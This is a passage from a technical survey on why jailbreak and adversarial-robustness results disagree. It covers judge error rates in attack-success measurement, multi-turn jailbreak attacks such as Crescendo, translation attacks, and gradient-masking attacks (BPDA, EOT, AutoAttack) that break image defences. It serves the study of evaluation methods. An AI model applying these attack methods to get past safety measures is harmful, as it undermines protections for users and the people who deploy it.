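A judge makes two kinds of error, and both enter the expected ASR. For a single response per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues write

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})$ is the ASR the evaluator measures on average, and $\alpha$ is the true attack success probability. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failures it counts as successes.

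Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, both with $\alpha=0.5$, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured ASR is nevertheless 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. The error rates behind these figures follow from the formula:

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | (0.76 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.80 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
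| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.80 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

If B were an undefended model and A the same model with a defence, a reader would credit the defence with a 14-point improvement that doesn't exist. A defence that changes the style of a model's answers, for instance by adding warnings, could plausibly shift the judge's errors in this way.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true value:

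$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For system A this gives $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16)=0.5$. The correction works only if someone has measured the error rates on responses from that model under that attack, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers rarely include this measurement.

They also cite cases in which judges' errors differed between models. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, an error that was rare with other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT reversed the order, giving 64% and 36%.

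Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap. They ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests and scored the results with three judges. The simplest judge counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which uses written criteria from the StrongREJECT benchmark to assess whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

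One attack translates the request into a language that is scarce in training data and translates the answer back. Across the three models, it scored 96.0% with the phrase list, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under Qwen3. A review of 50 responses from Vicuna suggests why. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, so the response contained no refusal but didn't help the attacker.

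No judge was consistently stricter than the others. The classifier scored the nested-fiction attack at 0%, while Qwen3 scored it at 37.3%. The experiment covers only small models and a short list of requests, and nobody has checked the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels in this setting. Two of the attacks also used Qwen3 to write or select prompts, which may have favoured them when the same model scored the results. The figures show how much the choice of judge can change an ASR, but they don't establish the true rate for any attack.

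Human labels give a better idea of which judges to trust. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six widely used judges with human verdicts on two datasets, of 400 and 330 responses. Five of the six need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them came from their methods. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of responses in one dataset and 95.2% in the other. StrongREJECT's criteria came second, ahead of judges that give one overall verdict.

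A judge can have high accuracy and still report many false successes. Only 73 of the 330 responses in the smaller dataset were real successes, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would be right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, a common test suite, scored 85.5% on this dataset, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. Mu's figures imply that the judge counted about 85 successes, of which 55 were real, and missed another 18. The resulting ASR of 26% is close to the true 22% because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, which may not happen on a different model.

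Each dataset came from a group that had also designed one of the judges, so it might favour that group's definition of success. JADES did best on both, including the one its designers didn't build, so that bias probably doesn't explain its lead. Both datasets are in English, and their responses come from older models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing language-model judges against human labels. Judges with high scores on ordinary data can become unreliable when the attack or the target model changes, and individual judges' scores had no consistent connection with human assessments. Part of the disagreement with Mu may come from the test's design. Each pairing of model and attack contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so recognising an attack that usually works did not help a judge classify them. Both results support checking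 a judge on responses from the model and attack under test.

Repeated attempts make false positives a much bigger problem, because a single one is enough to count a goal as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would count 39.5% of goals as successes after 50 failed attempts each, if its errors were independent. On the same assumption, the 3.9% rate that Mu measured for JADES on the smaller dataset would produce 86%. The actual inflation should be smaller, because real errors probably cluster on certain goals and that dataset leaves out refusals, which are easier to judge. But a judge that is accurate enough for single responses may still produce far too many false successes when each goal gets 50 attempts.

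### Prompts that are not harmful

Even with a perfect judge, the ASR can be misleading if the prompts are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories, to break the usage policies of large AI companies. In some categories, 80–94% succeeded on the first try without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that some were harmless, which is a simpler explanation than that the models were very unsafe. The adult-content category, for example, included questions about dating apps and about how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable reading of the policies.

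Chu's group had also reported ASRs above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one of the ten prompts in that category. They considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Several prompts asked only whether the model could do something, so a "yes" did not mean the model had done it.

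A defence can look weak on such prompts because the model answers questions it should answer, or strong because the model refuses them, which makes it less useful without making anyone safer. Comparisons between categories are also flawed, because nobody has checked that getting a model to answer the hate speech prompts is as hard as getting it to answer the crime prompts. A higher ASR in one category may only mean that its prompts were easier.

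### Holding attempts and judges fixed

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured the effect of attempts and judges on five attacks that work through a conversation, leading the model towards a harmful answer over several turns. They used 159 harmful goals. In one setting each attack kept its original design, with up to 50 exchanges with the model. In the other, all five had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. The researchers scored success either with the attack's own judge or by requiring three judges to agree. The results for GPT-4o were:

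| Attack | Original attempts, own judge | Limited attempts, own judge | Original attempts, three judges | Limited attempts, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

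Crescendo rises from fourth place to first when all the attacks are compared with the same judge and the same number of attempts. Foot-In-The-Door falls from third to last, almost entirely because of the change of judge, while ActorBreaker's result depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. Crescendo's small gain under tighter limits is about eight goals out of 159 and may be due to chance.

Requiring judges to agree can only lower a score, and it also discards real successes that one judge missed. The scores in the right-hand column are more comparable across attacks, but not necessarily closer to the truth. The ranking of attacks also depends on the target. Against GPT-5, XTeaming beat Crescendo by 25.2% to 18.3% under the equal conditions.

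These differences also affect how much a defence appears to help. A defence tested on GPT-4o against Foot-In-The-Door could lower the ASR by up to 87 points under the attack's own judge, but by no more than 18 if three judges had to agree. Two papers could therefore report very different benefits for the same defence without either making an error.

### Training that looks like a defence

Image classifiers avoid most problems with judges, but many of their defences are ways of training the model, and everything else about the training can affect robustness too. A well-known case involves TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. Researchers generally regarded it as a substantial improvement on the plain method. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that most of the apparent gain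 came from when training stopped. They measured these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Method | At the best point in training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.9% | 49.4% |

The methods differ by less than one percentage point, whether both are stopped at their best point or both are run to the end. Stopping at the best point adds 8.2 points for plain training and 6.5 for TRADES. Comparing TRADES stopped early with plain training run to the end would therefore show an advantage of more than seven points, which could easily be credited to TRADES itself.

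The cause is overfitting. Beyond a certain point, further training makes the model more robust on its training images and less robust on new ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Rice and colleagues chose the best point using results on the test images, which slightly inflates the figures in the left-hand column, but they did so for both methods.

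Other settings also affect results. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) listed the settings behind 21 published methods and found that training ranged from 30 to 300 passes through the data. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal values small, also varied, and a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Small differences between the code for TRADES and the code that Rice and colleagues used changed robust accuracy by about five points, which is at least as large as many claimed improvements.

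Poor training settings can also make a good defence look weak. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with better settings, it reached the best score at the time on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Model size also affects the score. With the same training, a small network scored 48.5% on AutoAttack and a larger one 52.2%. Pang and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10 and warn that the best settings may differ elsewhere.

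Extra training data now strongly affects robustness results. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack, about three points above the previous best, using a large network and 500 million training samples, most of them synthetic. A smaller network also beat the previous leader by a point with less than a third of its parameters, because the smaller network's size better suited its training budget. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that with synthetic data, the choice of training method mattered less and model size mattered more. So if one defence beats another without extra data, the advantage may shrink when both have it.

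According to *VanillaBench* (2026), 26.5% of robust CIFAR-10 models and 23.7% of those for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, used additional data. Many newer models also start from a network someone else has already trained. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 combinations of dataset, starting network and training method. Older convolutional networks trained on large labelled datasets often performed best, although newer attention-based designs are increasingly popular. Part of a defence's score may therefore come from a good choice of starting network.

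The remedy is to change only the defence. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) does this for more than twenty fast adversarial training methods, using the same networks and training schedule and no outside data. However, a shared schedule may suit some methods better than others. Pang and colleagues' results for TRADES suggest that the fairest test would also tune each method separately, with equal effort.

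### Hosted models that change without notice

Two evaluators can follow the same procedure on a model with the same name and still test different models, because companies that host language models can change them at any time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, lower costs and new infrastructure among the reasons, and says that users often receive no notice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that GPT-4o had three dated versions, and that the default could change with each release. Other parts of the service, such as filters around the model, can also change.

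*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how common such changes are. It checked 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months, asking each for a single word fragment and recording the probabilities returned. It detected 37 suspected changes across 29 of the models, or about one model in seven. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. The method can detect a change, but not whether the model has become easier to attack.

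Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public. An open model stays fixed only when evaluators run their own copy and keep it. A hosting company may alter how its copy runs without changing the model's name.

A model update can change results enough to matter. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models on the same scientific prediction tasks for 18 months. In one case, the prediction error shifted sharply within a day, and the researchers could only later trace this to a November 2024 update. They advise authors to report the exact model version and the date of testing.

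Unannounced safety updates make results on defences especially hard to interpret. Suppose one paper reports that an attack beats a defence 60% of the time, and a later paper finds only 20%. The defence may be better than it first seemed, or the provider may have trained the underlying model to resist that attack in the meantime. Running the attack on the undefended model too helps to tell which. If the attack also succeeds less often there than it used to, the drop is probably due to a change in the model.

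### Details to extract before comparing two numbers

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another researcher would need to check a jailbreak result. Combined with the training details for image models, they give a reader the following points to look up in both papers:

| Detail | What to extract | What to do if the papers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Their number and source, and whether answering each prompt would really be harmful | Compare results on the items that both papers used |
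| Rule for success | No refusal, useful harmful help, or a completed action | Score the saved responses again under one rule |
| Attempts | Responses, searches and restarts per goal, when the attack stops, and whether one success is enough | Recount both at the smaller number of attempts |
| Model settings | Temperature, system instructions and maximum length of response | Rerun one test with the other paper's settings |
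| Judge | Version, instructions, threshold and error rates on this model and attack, and whether the attack also used it | Apply one validated judge to both sets of responses |
| Baseline | The undefended model's result with the same attempts, settings and judge | Run the missing baseline before crediting the defence |
| Training, for image models | Network, starting weights, data, schedule and how the authors chose the final version | Compare each defence with plain adversarial training under the same conditions |
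| Version and date | Exact model version, provider and dates of testing | Treat the results as coming from different models |
| Chance variation | Number of complete repeat runs and the spread between them | Disregard gaps no larger than the spread |

Many of these comparisons require the individual responses. Recounting attempts, for example, requires a log that shows their order. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation. They had to run new experiments for their case study because the saved data from earlier work was not detailed enough. If the details are missing from the paper and its authors can't provide them, the reader can't tell whether the two numbers conflict.

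## Attacks too weak to test an image defence

When two papers pass both checks and still disagree, one of the attacks was probably too weak. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so gradient masking has made many defences look more robust than they were.

### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, changes every pixel value by the full perturbation budget in a single step:

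$$x'=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Each number in the gradient $\nabla_x L$ is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. The sign function reduces each number to +1, −1 or 0, which discards its size and keeps only its sign.

FGSM would find the worst-case change exactly if the loss were a linear function of the pixel values. With slopes $g_i$, a change $\delta$ would raise the loss by $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. An L∞ budget lets each $\delta_i$ range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, so the increase would be largest when $\delta_i=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which is the change FGSM makes. But a neural network's loss is curved, so the slopes at the original image may be wrong a short distance away.

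Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $P_S$ moves any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02, two upward steps would take a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.54, and the projection would return it to 0.53. Evaluators often repeat the search from several random starting points, because one search can get stuck at a local peak.

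PGD remains a practical threat. Zhang and colleagues used the plain version in their attacks on commercial models.

Running PGD for more steps does not necessarily make it a stronger test. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran it for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes on well-known defended models. The loss usually levelled off early, at a lower value than their improved version of PGD reached. A paper that reports 1,000 steps may therefore have used a weaker attack than one that reports 100.

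### When the gradient is useless

Gradient masking can make PGD fail completely. For example, a toy model might take a single number as input, round it to the nearest 0.1, and output "cat" if the result is below 0.6. If the input is 0.53 and the budget is 0.05, the attacker may choose any number from 0.48 to 0.58.

The model rounds 0.53 to 0.5 and outputs "cat". After a tiny change in either direction, the value still rounds to 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the input. But 0.58 is within the budget and rounds to 0.6, which changes the answer. An evaluator who relied on PGD would wrongly count this input as robust.

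The attacker can find 0.58 by calculating the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. Suppose the model's score for "cat" falls steadily as the rounded number rises. Without rounding, the loss would rise with the input, so the substitute gradient points upwards. One step of 0.05 in that direction gives 0.58, which the real model, with rounding, misclassifies.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) turned this trick into a general method. They call gradient masking that results from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients", and distinguish three kinds.

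Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step such as rounding that has no useful slope. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence $g$ to get the model's answer, then replaces it with a smooth approximation when working backwards to the gradient. If the defence only cleans up the image, so that $g(x)\approx x$, the identity will do:

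$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

BPDA uses the approximation only in the backward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to produce the model's answer, the attack became far less effective or failed. Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

Stochastic gradients arise when a defence adds randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient calculated for one random draw may be useless for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) solves this by averaging over $n$ draws $t_i$:

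$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long calculations, such as a defence that improves the image in a loop before classifying it. Multiplying many slopes together can give a number too small or too large to use. The attacker can avoid this by reparameterisation, which means searching over a different variable $z$ and producing images $x=h(z)$ that the loop $g$ would leave unchanged, i.e. $g(h(z))=h(z)$. The attacker chooses an $h$ that is easy to differentiate, and the gradient passes through $h$ instead of the loop.

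### Re-evaluations from 2017 to 2020

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten recent methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated them all with attacks designed to evade detection. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose papers that argued for white-box robustness without a proof, which excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. They also included a detection method that its creators had not proposed as a defence. They evaluated each method under the threat model in its paper.

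| Method | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects altered images by their distance from neighbouring ones | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | Stochastic | 0% |
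| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar computer-generated one | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD attacks | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on attacks made for another model | None | 15% |

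Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of those as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. The percentages come from different datasets and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Defense-GAN's 55%, for instance, was measured on handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than photographs.

The original tests missed these weaknesses because their attacks were too weak. The test of stochastic activation pruning took only one gradient step, using one random draw. A later attack that averaged ten draws at each of many steps reduced accuracy to 0%. The test of random resizing tried a small set of fixed resizing patterns and measured 32.8% accuracy. The defence's paper described an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible, but such an attack, using EOT, reduced accuracy to 0%,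 even when it counted as a success only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

The PixelDefend paper likewise ruled out attacking the whole system, because this would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. It claimed 46% accuracy under attack with an ordinary classifier. BPDA avoided both problems and reduced that accuracy to 9%. Uesato and colleagues found a similar result with a different attack.

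By 2020 many authors were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these attacks could still be weak. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose authors had all tried such attacks. These three groups chose which defences to attack, so their results do not give a failure rate for defences in general.

### Why adversarial training held up

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that Madry and colleagues had claimed for adversarial training with PGD. Later attacks lowered it only slightly. Croce and Hein's attack, for example, lowered it from 47.04% to 44.04%.

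Madry and colleagues' method trains the model on the most damaging images that PGD can find and adds nothing that blocks the gradient. Attacks on the trained model can still follow the gradient, and they succeed on about half the images. They more likely fail on the rest because images that fool the model are rare or absent within the perturbation budget than because the gradient is masked. Madry and colleagues also checked for the usual signs of masking, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box one.

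Other defences added little to adversarial training and could make it less effective. PixelDefend gave an adversarially trained classifier no extra robustness. An adversarially trained model with thermometer encoding appeared to reach 80% accuracy under attack, but BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The model had been trained on a weaker attack from the thermometer encoding paper, so it never learned to resist BPDA.

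Athalye and colleagues also point out that adversarial training on L∞ attacks gives only limited protection against other kinds of change, and that researchers had found the method difficult on ImageNet.

### AutoAttack

Many evaluations were weak because their attacks used poor settings, such as a bad step size. Croce and Hein therefore designed AutoAttack to work without being tuned to each defence. They recommend it as the minimum test for any new defence.

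Two of AutoAttack's four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the permitted range and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far.

The two versions of Auto-PGD use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1. For example, if a model gives the correct class a score of 20 and two other classes scores of 5 and 2, the probability of the correct class is about 0.9999997. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the model's answers, but it brings that probability so close to 1 that a computer using single precision rounds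 it to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero.

The other version uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which the size of the scores does not affect:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{1st}}-s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the correct class's score, and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score of any other class. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, DLR is $(5-20)/(20-2)\approx-0.83$, and it stays the same if every score is multiplied by ten. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

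The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and succeeds if that change fits the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses the model's scores but no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Results for three CIFAR-10 models show why the attacks need to differ. Two are defences from 2020, one from Tianyu Pang's group and one from Chang Xiao's, and the third is Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model.

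| Robust accuracy | Pang's group | Xiao's group | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in the original paper | 31.4% | 52.4% | 47.04% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 39.99% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 32.34% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 79.28% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 20.44% | 53.10% |
| All four combined | 0.00% | 18.50% | 44.04% |

On the model from Pang's group, changing the attack's loss function reduced robust accuracy from 89.48% to zero. On the model from Xiao's group, FAB never succeeded, but the gradient-free attack did better than all the others, which is a sign of gradient masking. Robust accuracy against all the attacks combined is lower still because they succeeded on different images. On the adversarially trained model, the three gradient attacks gave robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other.

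Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Among 49 models without randomness, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its creators had used an attack that needed far more computation. AutoAttack also lowered all nine results for randomised defences, seven of them by more than 10 points. Many of the smaller drops were only two to five points, so most of these papers had overstated the robustness of a defence that partly worked.

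### RobustBench and attacks that beat the standard set

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that scores defended models with AutoAttack. They run the tests themselves. They exclude models that have zero gradients, have random components, or run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack tests these reliably. The leaderboard therefore compares similar models well but gives no score to many of the most disputed defences.

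Designers can also overfit their defences to a fixed set of attacks, so the leaderboard invites outsiders to submit stronger ones. It has a separate "best known" column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each defence, and it flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

In the 2021 version of the CIFAR-10 table, the top model had a best known accuracy of 66.56% at 8/255. In a later copy on Carlini's website, the top model is at 71.07% and was trained with 50 million synthetic images. The next two models' AutoAttack scores are also nearly the same as their best known scores where both are listed, which suggests that AutoAttack is a good test of this type of model.

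In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, the top model scores 42.67% against AutoAttack and 42.66% against a newer attack called MALT. The runner-up, MeanSparse, is the same model with an added component that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. It scores 44.78% against AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 2.1 points. But Auto-PGD with BPDA, which takes the new component into account, reduces its score to 42.25%, slightly below that of the model without the component.

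Researchers have also tried to improve on AutoAttack, the standard set of four manually chosen attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) instead searches automatically for good combinations. Talluri credits another method, Margin Decomposition, with beating AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, but that count is second-hand and does not include the size of the differences, so even a gap of 0.01 points would count as a win.

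### The dispute over diffusion purification

Diffusion purification combines several problems that made earlier defences hard to test. It adds random noise to an image to drown out any attack, then uses a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, to remove the noise in many small steps. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. DiffPure, the best-known version, takes about 100 denoising steps for a CIFAR-10 image.

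To attack a diffusion-based purification defence, an attacker has to calculate a gradient through a long, random process that needs a lot of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against these defences to these difficulties. Evaluators approximated the gradient instead. DiffPure's original evaluation used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned that method because it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

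*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) collected earlier results and added new ones obtained with corrected gradients. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the same type of classifier, and are based on a single purification of the final image. GDMP is a variant that uses the original image to guide the denoising.

| Gradient used by the attack | DiffPure | GDMP |
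|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 70.64% (adjoint method) | 90.06% (attack ignored the defence) |
| BPDA | – | 75.59% |
| Shortened denoising process | 48.28% | 24.53% |
| Exact gradient, by Kassis and colleagues | 48.05% | 19.53% |

GDMP's robust accuracy fell from 90% to below 20% as the gradients improved. But for DiffPure, the 2023 approximation with a shortened process had already produced almost the whole drop, so the exact gradient added little under this way of counting. *DiffAttack* had reported a slightly lower robust accuracy, 46.88%.

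Kassis and colleagues found errors in earlier code meant to calculate exact gradients. To save memory, such code stores the image after each denoising step and recalculates the rest later. Rounding in a popular software library could make the recalculated steps fall at slightly different times from the originals. In a test on one image at DiffPure's usual settings, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself.

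MimicDiffusion, a newer defence that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67% because of a different omission in the attack. Standard software ignores the guidance when it calculates gradients, so the attack had almost no gradient to follow. When the guidance was included and each test used 128 purifications, accuracy fell to 2.73% if one wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, and to 25.78% if the system took a majority vote.

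### How many purifications to count

Because purification is random, the same image may fool the classifier on one attempt and fail on the next. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that testing a single purification understates the risk from attackers who can resubmit an image. Kassis and colleagues agreed, and tested DiffPure with a larger classifier. Robust accuracy was 17.19% when any wrong label in ten purifications counted as a successful attack, and 39.45% when the system took a majority vote over ten.

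Some of the drop to 17.19% may come from repeated testing, which would produce random errors even without an attack. The evaluators tested ten purifications at every step of the attack, for up to 100 steps, and stopped at the first error. They used only one purification when measuring the 89.06% accuracy on unaltered images.

The majority vote gives a cleaner comparison because the classifier, budget and voting rule were the same for both attacks. Robust accuracy was 72.27% under BPDA and 39.45% under the exact gradient, so the difference of nearly 33 points is due to the attack. Voting helps the defender, and accuracy rose to 47.72% with 128 purifications, but the defence still failed on more than half the images.

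The two groups disagree about why earlier attacks failed. Wang and colleagues blame the averaging of gradients in EOT, which they say pulls the attack in conflicting directions. They designed an attack that concentrates on vulnerable purifications instead. Kassis and colleagues blame faulty gradients. After they corrected the code, Wang's attack beat the ordinary one on DiffPure by only three images out of 256 under majority voting, and did clearly worse on GDMP. But when a single error in ten runs counted as a success, Wang's attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for the ordinary attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute that difference to chance, but a seven-point gap on 256 images is larger than chance would usually produce.

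Kassis and colleagues also developed a low-frequency attack, which changes neighbouring pixels smoothly, so the added noise does not easily hide the changes. It left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. The attack limits the change to the image by a perceptual measure, not by keeping each pixel within 8/255 of its original value, so it shows a serious weakness in the defence but does not refute a claim about the 8/255 budget. The 39.45% and 47.72% figures are relevant to that claim.

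A newer purifier may do better. *TARO* (2026) reports that the low-frequency attack reduced the robustness of two standard purifiers to 0.0%, while its own method remained substantially more robust. But the test used 64 images in each of three trials and averaged 20 random draws per gradient, compared with 128 in Kassis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. Fewer draws make the gradient noisier, so the new purifier was tested against a weaker version of the attack than DiffPure was.

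Weak tests persist partly because stronger ones are slow to run. Kassis and colleagues needed about 53 seconds on a powerful graphics processor to compute one gradient averaged over 128 draws. At that rate, a full 100-step attack takes almost an hour and a half per image. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) still relies on BPDA with EOT because calculating gradients through the full process takes too much computing. The paper's defence protects a detector of fake speech, so results on images don't transfer directly. But BPDA missed most of GDMP's weakness, so a good score against BPDA is poor evidence that a purifier is robust.

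### TRADES and masking that depends on the random seed

Even adversarial training can produce masking by accident. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network with the same settings several times, changing only the random seed. Some runs produced models that looked more robust than usual under PGD but were much less robust under AutoAttack. They give these results for one run of each kind on CIFAR-100:

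| | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable model does better on the first two measures, but under AutoAttack it is only about half as robust as the other model. Most of the difference comes from Square Attack, which doesn't need a gradient.

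Li and colleagues trace the problem to what TRADES minimises:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

The first term is cross-entropy, which rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second measures how much the model's output changes when an attacker alters the image, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. TRADES compares the output under attack with the model's own output on the original image, whereas plain adversarial training compares it with the correct label. The model can reduce the second term by making the loss so jagged that the training attack no longer finds a large change. Researchers had already abandoned logit pairing, a related method, because it caused masking.

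How often this happens depends on the settings. Li and colleagues called a run unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 with $\beta=3$, all ten runs were unstable at a batch size of 128 (images per training step), seven of ten at 256, and none at 512. With $\beta=6$, one of 30 runs across these batch sizes was unstable. On CIFAR-10, where researchers most often test TRADES, one run in six was unstable at $\beta=1$ and none were at higher values.

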